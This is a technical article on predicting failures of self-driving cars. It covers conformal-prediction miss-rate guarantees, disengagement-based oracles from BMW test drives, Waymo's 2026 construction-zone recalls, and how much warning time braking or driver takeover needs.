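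The proof takes only a few lines. Rank all $n+1$ failures by score, breaking ties at random. Because they are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ ranks. The oracle misses it only if its score is below $s_{(k)}$, and it must then have one of the $k$ lowest ranks. Therefore

$$P(\text{miss}) \leq \frac{k}{n+1} \leq \frac{e(n+1)}{n+1} = e$$

The guarantee holds no matter how the oracle computes its scores or how good they are. The proof uses only failures, so their share of the recordings doesn't matter. Developers can collect failures on purpose without weakening the guarantee, as long as these are the same kinds of failures the car will have later.

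### Nineteen failures or ninety-nine

With 19 failures and an accepted miss rate of 5%, $e(n+1)$ is 1, so the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores and the chance of missing the next failure is at most 1/20. With 99 failures, $k$ is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score and the chance is at most 5/100.

Both give the same 5%, but the threshold from 99 failures is much more stable. If one of the 19 crashes scored 0.02, the threshold would drop to 0.02 and the oracle would raise an alarm almost constantly. With 99 failures, up to four crashes could score that low without lowering the threshold to 0.02.

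With 18 failures, $e(n+1)$ is 0.95 and $k$ is zero, so there is no score to use. Taking the lowest score anyway would allow a miss rate of 1/19, or 5.3%. With nine failures, it would allow 10%. A developer could halve that 10% by raising the alarm half the time regardless of the score, but the oracle would then flag at least half of all safe moments. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) prove in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that no rule based only on the order of the scores can do better. To keep the miss rate within $e$, such a rule must have a false positive rate of at least $1-(n+1)e$, which is 50% with nine failures.

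An accepted miss rate of 1% requires at least 99 failures, and 0.1% requires 999.

### The driver-warning experiment

Luo and colleagues tested the method on recordings of real traffic. Their system was meant to warn a driver when another road user was about to come too close, so they defined "unsafe" by a small distance rather than a crash. They forecast everyone's movements with an existing model, Trajectron++, and used the predicted distance as the score. They counted a distance in the car's direction of travel as shorter than the same distance to the side.

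The recordings came from nuScenes and from a larger collection by the company Lyft. Trajectories from one scene resemble each other, so the researchers drew only one from each scene. This left 50 to 70 unsafe cases for setting the threshold on nuScenes and about 50 on Lyft. They repeated each test 100 times with different random splits of the data.

For target miss rates such as 5% on nuScenes and 2% to 10% on Lyft, the average miss rate stayed within the proven bound and was within one or two percentage points of the target. The false positive rate on nuScenes was well below 1%. Luo and colleagues round $k$ differently, which adds $1/(n+1)$ to their bound, so they recommend setting the target slightly below the miss rate one wants.

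This is a very good result, but the task was probably easier than predicting crashes. A vehicle that will soon be too close is often fairly close already, and its distance is the quantity that defines the failure.

The researchers also argue that misses did not cluster, because the miss rate varied little between splits. At a target of 4% on Lyft, however, its variance was 0.0019, a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than the target. Chance alone would produce a similar spread with about 50 unsafe cases for setting the threshold and about 50 more for testing it. The spread is therefore not evidence of clustering, but the experiment used one trajectory per scene, so it could hardly have revealed clustering within a drive.

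### An average over calibration sets

The 5% is an average over all the sets of past failures a developer might have collected. But each developer has only one set, and the threshold calculated from it may be too high.

Suppose the failures are independent and the threshold is the lowest of 19 failures' scores. The true miss rate exceeds $x$ only if none of the 19 came from the lowest-scoring share $x$ of all failures, which has probability $(1-x)^{19}$. The true miss rate therefore has a 38% chance of exceeding 5% and a 14% chance of exceeding 10%. If the threshold is instead the fifth-lowest score of 99 failures, the chance of exceeding 5% rises to 44%, but the chance of exceeding 10% falls to 2.5%.

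A stricter threshold can make the guarantee hold for most individual sets. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes the existing Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, which chooses which ranked score to use as the threshold so that the miss rate stays below the limit with high probability. A developer who uses the lowest score needs 59 failures instead of 19 to be 95% sure that the miss rate is below 5%, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 5%.

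*Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) has a simpler but more demanding correction for a fixed set of recordings. In the notation used here, it replaces $e$ with

$$e - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2n}}$$

where $\beta$ is the accepted chance of an unlucky set. With both $e$ and $\beta$ at 5%, the result is positive only with about 600 failures or more.

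### Bounds on both kinds of error

In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) derive a bound on both misses and false alarms that also holds with high probability over training sets. They tested it on a drone and a robot arm, not on cars.

Their method trains the oracle and bounds its error at the same time. Training produces a probability distribution over networks, from which the robot draws one to use as its oracle. With $N$ training runs, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

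$$\text{expected error} \leq \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{D + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

$D$ measures how far training has moved the distribution from where it started, so an oracle that changes a lot to fit its examples gets a weaker bound. With 10,000 runs, $\delta$ = 1% and $D$ = 10, the square root is 0.032, so a training error of 10% gives a bound of 13.2%.

The drone chose a path using depth images and sometimes hit an obstacle. It needed half a second to stop, so the oracle had to predict a collision at least that far ahead. The arm had to lift a mug without knocking it hard. In the table, "error" is the share of runs with a missed failure or a false alarm.

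| Task | Runs that failed, simulation | Bound on error | Error, simulation | Error, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, scattered obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Arm, best grasping policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Arm, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Arm, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

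The bounds are close to the measured errors in simulation. In one case, the measured error on the real arm slightly exceeded its bound, but 30 trials are too few to conclude much from this. None of the errors on real drone flights was a missed crash.

But a bound on total error is of little use when failures are rare. If a drone crashed in one flight in 1,000, an oracle that never raised an alarm would have an error of only 0.1%. Farid and colleagues therefore derive separate bounds for misses and false alarms. These bounds depend on how many examples of the rarer outcome the training set contains. They acknowledge that meaningful guarantees are hard to get for a system that succeeds 99.9% of the time. Their drone oracle used 20,000 simulated environments, even though the policy it monitored crashed in at least a quarter of its flights.

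Farid and colleagues also say that getting a high-probability guarantee from conformal prediction is computationally intractable except in very simple settings. Setting one threshold on a finished oracle's scores seems to be such a setting, because the calculation with 59 failures can be done on a pocket calculator.

### What happens to false alarms

Conformal prediction's guarantee on missed failures holds for any score, but with a weak score the system meets it by raising the alarm most of the time. Luo and colleagues show this with a second system, which predicted whether a robot would fail to pick up an object. With a sensible score and a 5% target, it missed 5% of failures and flagged 11% of successful grasps. When they replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the target for targets between 5% and 10%, but the system flagged 90% to 95% of successful grasps.

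A driving example lies between these extremes. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (October 2026) monitored SimLingo, an end-to-end driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Their oracle gave a general-purpose vision-language model the view from the car with the planned path drawn on it. They counted a plan as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds without replanning would cause a collision.

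When the researchers asked two models, Qwen and Cosmos, to identify unsafe frames, the models flagged 4.6% and 39.1% of them, respectively. The researchers then trained a small classifier on each model's latent representation and set thresholds intended to catch 90% of unsafe frames. These oracles flagged 89.6% and 88.4% of unsafe frames, but also 51.8% and 44.5% of safe ones. With Qwen, about a quarter of the flagged frames were unsafe, although unsafe frames made up 16% of the test set. Unsafe frames would be far rarer on a road, so nearly every alarm there would be false.

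Only a better score can lower both misses and false alarms. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a warning system for a quadcopter learned from 25 unsafe runs. Adding safe runs to the data reduced false alarms without weakening the guarantee on misses. A developer can also set the threshold on successful runs, as *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does for robots. This limits the share of successful runs that trigger a false alarm, but doesn't limit misses.

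### Frames from one drive

Nineteen crashes give the developer only 19 independent examples, because frames from one crash show the same vehicles in nearly the same positions. A simulator that records 20 frames a second yields 60 frames in the last three seconds before each crash, or 1,140 in total, but $n$ in the formula should be 19, not 1,140.

The problem applies to Marques and colleagues' study, whose 40,455 frames came from 90 drives in 30 scenarios. They acknowledge that the correlated frames break exchangeability, so the theory did not guarantee the 89.6% they measured.

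*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) shows how much the result depends on what counts as an independent sample. Patel and Jung tested whether a threshold chosen for a laser-based car detector in one condition still met its limit after a change of distance, weather or dataset. The limit applied to wrong detections, not driving failures. When they treated every frame as independent, 168 of 240 tests gave a clear answer, but only five did when they counted each continuous recording once. To show with 95% confidence that a 1% limit holds, they would have needed at least 299 recordings without a wrong detection, and the nuScenes validation set has 150.

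Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, avoid the problem by treating a whole drive as one example. Their method predicts how much room a planned path will leave around the car over the next four seconds, then subtracts a correction based on past errors. The correction uses only the worst error from each drive, so moments within a drive can depend on each other in any way. On 150 test drives from the nuPlan recordings, the actual clearance was at least the corrected prediction in 93.3% to 96.7% of cases, against a target of 90%. But each drive contributed only one moment, so the experiment did not test the method on dependent moments.

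Using one example per drive still doesn't make misses independent after deployment. Luo and colleagues point out that this hardly matters to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision. It matters more to a company with thousands of cars, because one unusual storm could cause many misses on the same day.

### New cities, weather and software

The 5% is also an average over situations. If 80% of failures happen on dry roads and 20% in rain, an oracle that misses 1% of the dry-road failures and 21% of the rain failures still averages 5%. Marques and colleagues note that no method can guarantee a rate for every individual input from finite data without further assumptions.

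If the proportion of rain then changes, the average changes too. With half of the failures in rain, the same oracle would miss 11%.

In Marques and colleagues' experiment, a guarantee failed. They set a single threshold for all unsafe frames, aiming to miss at most 10% of them. On scenarios they had not used to set the threshold, it missed 22.5% with Qwen and 19.5% with Cosmos.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, found a similar effect in a camera-based object detector. They set its threshold using data from clear days, allowing it to miss 20% of objects, but at night it missed 28% to 36%. They measured missed objects, not driving failures, but an oracle that relies on the detector's list of objects would have the same problem.

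AUROC may not reveal such a change. In Patel and Jung's study, about 9% of the detections that passed one threshold were wrong in clear weather and 17% in rain, while AUROC rose slightly from 0.844 to 0.856. The score ranked detections just as well in rain, but more of them were wrong.

Chang and Ahmed calculated a separate correction for each city from 50 drives. When they used a single forecast of the traffic, the correction was 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh, 0.66 in Boston and 2.70 in Singapore. A few large errors caused the Singapore figure, so it doesn't show that Singapore is harder to drive in. But a company that used its Pittsburgh correction in Singapore could be badly wrong. When they instead averaged over the worst 10% of many sampled forecasts, all three corrections were below 0.25 metres. The more cautious prediction seems to have made the correction vary much less between cities.

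New software can break the guarantee even on the same roads. If developers retrain the driving system to handle situations where it used to crash, its remaining failures will be of other kinds. Chang and Ahmed require the forecasting and planning software to stay fixed after calibration. Strictly, a company that updates its software every month would need a new set of failures every month.

### Repairing the guarantee

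The most direct remedy is to recalibrate by collecting new failures and calculating a new threshold. This works only if conditions stay stable long enough for the developer to use the new threshold. Luo and colleagues consider recalibration feasible because about 50 unsafe cases are enough. Collecting that many is plausible for close approaches, but much less so for crashes on real roads. Simulated crashes are easy to produce, but using them requires simulated and real failures to be exchangeable, which is difficult to check without real ones.

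A manufacturer that changes a sensor may be able to reuse its old labels. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) transfers a calibration to a new kind of input using unlabelled pairs of observations. For a new camera, these pairs could come from driving with the old and new cameras at once. The method wouldn't help if the car itself now failed in different ways.

Developers can also set a separate threshold for each group of conditions. Taylor and colleagues did this for weather and time of day, and brought missed objects back within the 20% limit at night. This produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Group-wise thresholds assume exchangeability within each group, and the car has to identify which group it is in. The researchers' camera-based weather estimators could not reliably detect fog. Each group also needs its own failures, at least 19 for a 5% miss rate. Four kinds of weather,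 day and night, and three cities make 24 groups, which need at least 456 failures.

Weighting makes better use of the recordings by giving more influence to past failures that resemble current conditions. Suppose that 90 of 99 past failures happened on dry roads and nine in rain, but half of the failures in a new city happen in rain. Each rain failure should count ten times as much as a dry one. The guarantee holds if these proportions are right and rain failures in the new city score like those in the old one. Nobody knows the proportions exactly. Taylor and colleagues point out that a more general form of weighting, which allows for arbitrary changes, has an unknown error term in its bound, so its weights are educated guesses.

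Marques and colleagues used local weighting, which sets the threshold for each image mostly from similar past images. With Qwen, this raised the share of unsafe frames flagged from 77.5% to 89.6%, but it also raised false positives from 27.7% to 51.8%. Lowering the single threshold used for all images might have worked as well. Local weighting doesn't provide a guarantee by itself, and the correction that adds one again assumes exchangeability.

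Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, address changing conditions with a generative model and a robust version of conformal prediction, which widens the safety margin to cover differences between the model's data and reality. They tested it on motion planning in the ORCA simulator. Robust methods assume an upper limit on these differences. If the limit is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the oracle raises unnecessary false alarms.

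Adaptive methods, which Luo and colleagues suggest for future work, make the weakest assumptions about the world. They adjust the setting after every failure:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t + \eta\,(e - m_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is the miss rate used to set the current threshold, $m_t$ is 1 if the oracle missed the latest failure and 0 if it caught the failure, and $\eta$ sets the step size. With a target of 5% and $\eta$ = 0.02, a miss lowers $e_t$ from 5% to 3.1%, which makes the oracle more cautious. Each catch raises $e_t$ by 0.1 percentage points, so 19 catches bring it back to 5%. Over a long enough sequence of failures, the average miss rate approaches the target even if conditions keep changing.

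The method requires knowing about every failure, including those the oracle caught. This is difficult because of Cluitmans' problem of telling a prevented crash from a false alarm. The sequence also has to be long. If a car fails once in 830 hours, those 19 catches after a single miss would take nearly two years of continuous driving.

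## Do oracles predict failures on real roads?

Crashes of real self-driving cars are too rare to train an oracle on, and almost too rare to test one on. SelfOracle's 77% recall and EvoEye's 76% were both measured in simulators, where researchers can produce a collision every half minute. Test drives on real roads usually have a safety driver, who takes over before the car hits anything.

Researchers can use two substitutes for real failures. They can run a planner on recordings of human driving, where its plans never move the car. Or they can collect recordings of disengagements, the moments on a test drive when the safety driver or the car itself switched the automation off. In disengagement recordings, the driving system controlled the car until the automation was switched off.

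### Disengagements on BMW's test drives

The main evidence of this second kind comes from a series of studies at the Technical University of Munich that used recordings from BMW's development vehicles. *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) used three months of drives. Its oracle received only the car's state and the number of objects the car had detected, and predicted disengagements up to seven seconds ahead with more than 80% accuracy. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2021) used the car's planned paths instead, with more than 2,600 disengagements from over six months of drives.

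Kuhn's doctoral thesis, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022), describes the method in more detail and extends it to camera images. The cars drove in a prototype autonomous mode on city streets and motorways around Munich, by day and night and in rain, fog and snow. Six months of driving produced 2,549 disengagements. Kuhn took the ten seconds before each one, added the same number of random ten-second stretches of undisturbed driving, and set aside a tenth of the data for testing, or 255 recordings of each kind.

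The simplest oracle in the thesis receives five measurements ten times a second: speed, steering angle, forward and sideways acceleration, and rate of turn. A small neural network with memory computes a probability of failure from the last three seconds of measurements, and a moving average over the last 30 outputs smooths the result. The image-based oracle uses the differences between camera frames taken one second apart, which highlight whatever is moving relative to the camera.

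For comparison, Kuhn adapted two existing methods that need no recorded failures. One trains a second network to steer and treats a difference between its steering and the car's as a warning. The other measures how much the steering angles of five such networks vary, like the ensembles described earlier. Accuracy here is the share of moments an oracle classified correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

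| Oracle | Accuracy | AUROC | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with a second network | 56.6% | 0.578 | 18.2 ms |
| Spread of five networks | 63.1% | 0.635 | 81.4 ms |
| State of the car | 78.2% | 0.846 | 3.8 ms |
| Camera images | 83.6% | 0.917 | 59.5 ms |

An oracle that used the planned paths was 79.6% accurate, and one that combined state, images and planned paths was 89.1% accurate. The combined oracle still predicted over 86% of the disengagements seven seconds ahead, with a false positive rate below 15%.

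The planned paths are the most interesting of these inputs. Each plan consists of 30 points for the next three seconds, and the car makes a new plan ten times a second. Kuhn and colleagues reasoned that a car in difficulty keeps changing its mind, and that this shows in the plans before it shows in the driving. In one recording, the car repeatedly planned to move into the left lane but stayed in the right one. The planned turn became sharper each time, until the car planned to stop and the safety driver took over. On average, the planned paths had a total curvature of about 25° in undisturbed driving and more than 45° in the last four seconds before a disengagement. (The thesis's formula gives an average over 28 points instead of a total, but 25° at every point would take the car through almost two full circles in three seconds.)

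### Failing, or just driving slowly in town?

These are good results for real roads, but several things make them look better than they are.

Half of the test recordings end in a disengagement, but disengagements are much rarer in normal driving. At a false positive rate of 15%, the alarm would be on for about nine minutes of every hour of driving without a disengagement. If the car disengaged once an hour, only about 1% of the alarm time would fall in the seven seconds before a disengagement.

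The seven seconds also come from the design of the test. The recordings last ten seconds and the oracle needs three seconds of data, so its first prediction comes seven seconds before the end. Kuhn did not measure whether the oracle would have made the same prediction a minute earlier.

I think it quite possibly would have, at least in the version that uses only the state of the car.

The oracle's accuracy at that point was already above 75%, even though its five inputs contain no information about the road ahead and, at 50 km/h, whatever caused the disengagement is still nearly 100 metres away. This is probably because disengagements tend to happen in slow, complicated city traffic, while a random stretch of undisturbed driving is often faster and simpler. Kuhn found that the cars drove much more slowly on average throughout the recordings that ended in a disengagement. The oracle's mistakes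 fit this pattern. The disengagements it missed happened at speeds more than 50% higher than those it caught, and the undisturbed stretches it wrongly flagged were driven about half as fast as those it classified correctly.

If 80% of disengagements but only 20% of undisturbed stretches came from slow city traffic, an oracle that raised the alarm in all slow city traffic would be 80% accurate, even though it could not tell failures from normal driving in that traffic. A fairer test would compare each disengagement with an undisturbed drive through the same junction at a similar speed.

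This doesn't explain everything, because the state-based oracle became noticeably more accurate in the last three seconds before a disengagement, when the cars were braking harder. So it did respond to something in those seconds, but three seconds is a much shorter warning than seven.

The smoothing would also delay alarms in a moving car. In the test, the moving average restarts with each recording, so no earlier scores affect the first predictions. On the road, the average would include scores from the previous three seconds. If the raw score jumped from 0.1 to 0.8 and stayed there, the average would take 1.8 seconds to pass 0.5.

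### Why a takeover is an imperfect label

A disengagement shows that someone lost confidence in the car or that a safety check flagged a possible problem, but Kuhn acknowledges that not every disengagement would have ended in a crash.

Safety drivers are supposed to take over early. If a driver brakes because a cyclist is wobbling, nobody finds out whether the car would have braked half a second later. Drivers also take over when the car is just annoying, such as when it hesitates at a roundabout or holds up traffic. The car that could not change lanes had planned to stop, which may have been safe. An oracle trained on such cases learns to predict when safety drivers will be impatient or afraid.

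The opposite error is harder to find. If a distracted driver doesn't disengage the system when the car passes a pedestrian much too closely, the recording counts as undisturbed driving. The oracle then learns to treat this situation as safe.

The car triggers an automatic disengagement when, for instance, it comes too close to another vehicle or its confidence in a detected object drops too low. Predicting one a few seconds early could help the driver, but the car's own checks would have detected the problem anyway. Predicting manual disengagements is more valuable because they include failures that those checks missed. The accuracy figures above combine both kinds, so they don't show how well the oracle predicts the manual ones.

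Researchers can try to clean the labels. *DRARL* (2025), a method for improving a driving policy using disengagements, first separates "casual" disengagements from failures of the policy. In one test it correctly identified 2,221 of 2,400 frames as casual, or 92.5%. To tell them apart, it checks whether any road user moved in a way that a model of normal traffic rates as very improbable, such as a pedestrian who seemed about to yield but sped up. A takeover at an ordinary junction could therefore be misclassified as casual if only the car itself behaved abnormally.

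### Recordings of human driving

Most of the newer road evidence, including the RiskMonitor tests and the 2026 audit of latents, comes from the other substitute, which is running a planner on recordings.

The audit and the BMW studies both find that the car's state and planned path predict a good deal. Advani and colleagues also caution that on nuScenes, a planner given only the car's own motion performs competitively with planners that use cameras. Much of the driving in these recordings must therefore be easy to predict from how the car is already moving. An oracle may do well on such data and still do poorly in the rare moments when the traffic matters.

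False alarms remain a problem on real images. When Advani and colleagues fixed the threshold in advance, their best oracle for the lane-mapping network flagged 33% of frames. The network's average lane error was 0.65 metres in those frames and 0.43 metres in the rest. The difference is real, but a car could hardly hand over control that often.

### From the simulator to a vehicle

A direct test of transfer would set up an oracle in a simulator and then use it, unchanged, on a real car. Much of the research on transfer tests the driving model instead. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2022) ran driving networks on a Donkey Car, a small self-driving model car, and on a simulated copy of it. They disturbed the camera images in the same ways in both and compared the resulting behaviour. Many results carried over to the physical car, but some did not. This supports using simulators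 to look for a driving model's weaknesses, but it doesn't show that an oracle's threshold or false positive rate carries over, because real images differ from simulated ones even when the driving is the same. SelfOracle, for example, would probably classify every real image as unfamiliar until somebody retrained it.

Some evidence comes from small physical vehicles. Kuhn describes an experiment by Richter and Roy, who trained an autoencoder on images from the buildings in which a radio-controlled car had learned to drive. The autoencoder identified every new hallway as unfamiliar, and the car avoided collisions by switching to a slower, safer way of driving. SelfOracle uses the same principle, but this experiment didn't test whether an oracle can transfer from simulated to real images, because the training images were real too. Kuhn also points out that the new buildings often looked drastically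 different, with floors of another colour, for example. Unfamiliar things on a road are usually smaller and visible for less time.

Farid and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They trained oracles for a drone and a robot arm in simulation, then tried them on the real robots. The oracles made few errors, though the number of trials was small.

Kuhn's two comparison methods allow a rougher check against earlier results. The first uses the spread of several networks' steering angles, which had worked well on simulated tracks in Grewal and colleagues' study. An earlier study had predicted simulated crashes using Monte Carlo dropout in a single network, which Kuhn replaced with an ensemble of five. On the BMW recordings, the ensemble reached an AUROC of only 0.635, and seven seconds before a disengagement it was no better than guessing. The other method uses disagreement with a second network.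 It had predicted a Tesla's disengagements on motorways five seconds ahead with 90% accuracy, but its accuracy on the BMW recordings was 56.6%.

The step from simulation to reality doesn't explain all of this, since the Tesla study used a real car too. In a city, a network without route information can't determine whether the car should turn left or go straight on, so its output will often differ from the car's actions even when nothing is wrong. The network's steering causes the failures on a simulated track, but many of the BMW disengagements probably had little to do with steering. The networks being compared were also not driving the BMW. Still, a high score on an empty simulated track was clearly a poor guide to how well these methods would work in Munich.

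### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers without a safety driver to correct the cars' mistakes. In 2026, several of the cars drove into closed freeway construction zones.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator on 17 June, lists 13 cases of cars driving into construction zones, over three days. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered the roadworks. Waymo restricted its freeway driving after the April events and again in May, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. In a statement quoted by Quartz (2026), the company said it had "identified an area of improvement regarding performance around freeway construction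 zones."

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June, according to the updated report that NHTSA received on 2 July. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one.

The problem continued on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (quoted in Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard"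 warning*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It said the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports two later recalls covering all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes and the other police hand signals. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for the freeway-lane problem.

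### Would the research labels have covered these failures?

Driving at speed into a construction zone is a failure because people may be working there, but most of the oracles described so far were trained or scored on narrower definitions of failure.

| What counts as a failure | Does it cover entering a closed lane without hitting anything? |
|---|---|
| Collision within three seconds (Cheng and colleagues) | No |
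| Collision or leaving the road (Stocco and colleagues) | No, because a closed lane is still part of the road |
| Plan that comes within a metre of another road user (Xiong and colleagues) | Only if a worker or vehicle was that close |
| Collision, red-light or stop-sign violation, or departure from the route (Liang and colleagues) | Not unless somebody adds lane closures to the list |
| Plan more than two metres from a human's path on average (Advani and colleagues) | Probably, if a human drove the same stretch and obeyed the closure |
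| Disengagement (Kuhn) | Probably, if a safety driver was on board |

The route label could even be backwards in the Phoenix cases. If the planned route led up a closed ramp, the car that drove into the roadworks was following the route, and a car that made a detour would have departed from it.

Stocco and colleagues start by defining failure broadly, as a breach of any of the system's requirements, which includes entering a closed lane. The gap arises when researchers turn that definition into something a simulator can count. Collisions are easy to count, but somebody has to think of adding cones, signs and a rule about what they mean before a simulator can count lane-closure violations.

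Disengagements are the best of these labels here, since a safety driver would presumably have taken over before or soon after the car passed the cones. But an oracle trained on the BMW disengagements might still have missed the Waymo failures. When a car enters a closed lane at speed on a smooth path, the state-based oracle's input resembles undisturbed driving, and this oracle mostly missed the faster disengagements. The image-based oracle might have done better, since in one BMW recording some of the image networks Kuhn tested based a correct prediction partly on a crane at a construction site. But an oracle that treats roadworks as a sign of failure would also raise the alarm whenever the car passed them correctly.

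The scoring rules would also need to change. Researchers ignore alarms raised after a crash, because they are useless by then. A car that has just passed the cones has already failed, but it may have hundreds of metres to go before it reaches anyone. An oracle should get some credit for an alarm in that interval, because it could still prevent an injury.

Even with the right label, there would be few examples. The 13 entries in the spring happened on only three days, and the seven on 18 May may well have had a single cause. The 13 probably count as far fewer independent failures, and conformal prediction needs 19 to set a threshold with a miss rate of 5%.

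### Did the cars register a problem?

For the Phoenix entries, Waymo told NHTSA that the cars "did not recognize" the ramp closure signs. For the Bay Area entries, it attributed the failures to wrongly prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction ...". The public record therefore doesn't show which error or errors each of the seven cars made.

The inputs an oracle would have needed depend on whether the car recognised the closure. If it did but gave more weight to another hazard, the driving system already had the necessary information, and an oracle that compared the detected cones with the planned path could have found that the path went between them. If the car never recognised the closure, an oracle that used the same list of objects would have missed it too. It would have needed the raw images or a source outside the car. The Phoenix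 construction zones were planned in advance, so a current list of closures could have exposed the mistake without any prediction. Waymo's remedy included operational changes to identify such zones better.

The record is clearer for another Waymo recall. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads the cars might "slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. Because the fault lay in how the cars responded to a hazard they had detected, a better oracle would have added little.

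The construction-zone report contains no comparable statement. It doesn't indicate whether any car slowed down after entering, whether its confidence dropped, whether it asked for help, or who noticed the problem first. Waymo left the field for "any warning that can occur" blank, but this is weak evidence either way because the standard form covers all kinds of vehicle defects, and the field isn't specific to internal risk scores.

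The June software, which slows the car when it "may be in a construction zone", amounts to a simple self-check after the fact. Waymo has not said in the recall report how the car makes that judgement or how often it is wrong, and the November entries don't show whether the check failed or came too late. To find out whether an oracle could have helped, Waymo would have to run one on the sensor recordings from all these entries and on recordings of cars that passed roadworks correctly, then count the alarms in both.

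## What can the car do with a warning?

The mildest response to an alarm is to slow down, as Waymo's June software does when the car may be in a construction zone. The car could also switch to a simpler planner, stop, ask a remote assistant for help, or hand control to a person on board. Some of these responses need less than two seconds and others nearly twenty, but most of the oracles described so far give two or three seconds of warning.

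### Braking from 30 mph

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, and needs half a second after an alarm to start braking. With speed $v$, delay $\rho$ and constant deceleration $a$, it comes to a full stop after

$$t_{stop} = \rho + \frac{v}{a}$$

This is 3.9 seconds at 4 metres per second squared and 2.7 seconds at 6, so a two-second warning looks too short for either.

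But the car doesn't have to be stationary by the time it would have crashed. It only has to stop before it reaches the obstacle, and braking delays its arrival. The stop takes a distance of $v\rho + v^2/2a$, which the car would have covered at its original speed in

$$t_{warn} = \rho + \frac{v}{2a}$$

For a stationary obstacle, this is the warning the car needs.

| From 30 mph, with half a second of delay | Braking at 4 m/s² | Braking at 6 m/s² |
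|---|---|---|
| Time to a full stop | 3.9 s | 2.7 s |
| Distance to a full stop | 29.1 m | 21.7 m |
| Warning needed to stop in time | 2.2 s | 1.6 s |
| Result of a two-second warning | Hits the obstacle at 10 mph | Stops 5 m short |
| Result of a one-second warning | Hits the obstacle at 25 mph | Hits the obstacle at 22 mph |

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, uses the same formula to define which cut-ins a car must be able to avoid. It assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.35 seconds.

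Slowing down can also prevent a collision without a full stop. If a pedestrian is crossing and the car has two seconds of warning, gentle braking at 4 metres per second squared makes the car arrive about 0.8 seconds later. At a normal walking pace, the pedestrian is then about a metre further on, which may be just enough. If the lane beside it is free, the car can steer around an obstacle instead, and a sideways move takes about the same time at any speed. Moving two metres to the side takes 1.4 seconds if the sideways acceleration is 4 metres per second squared in one direction and then the other. With the half-second delay, the car needs 1.9 seconds of warning to do this at 70 mph, whereas stopping short of a stationary obstacle requires 3.1 seconds even with the harder braking.

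EvoEye's average lead times of 2.3 and 2.5 seconds would therefore often be enough at 30 mph, at least for the collisions it detected. But they may overstate the time available, because the formula assumes that the car would have kept its speed until the crash. If Apollo was already braking when the alarm came, a fallback could have helped less.

### Handing over, stopping and asking for help

A person needs much longer to respond. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how drivers take over from automation. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases, in which average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. In another set of 1,143 takeovers, from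 four manufacturers' cars, the mean was 1.14 seconds. The distributions usually have a long tail of slow drivers, so a system designed for the average driver would give many people too little time.

Even the average driver would be too slow in the braking example. In 2.72 seconds at 30 mph, the car travels 36 metres. If the warning came when the car was three seconds from a stationary obstacle, the driver would have less than four metres left to brake and would still hit it at about 26 mph.

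Studies in the review recommend giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds. On average, this leaves them about 6 seconds beyond the takeover time to understand the situation and carry out a manoeuvre. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites evidence that a quick takeover isn't necessarily safe, because safety also depends on how well the driver understands the situation. If the request comes very early, though, drivers may take it for a false alarm.

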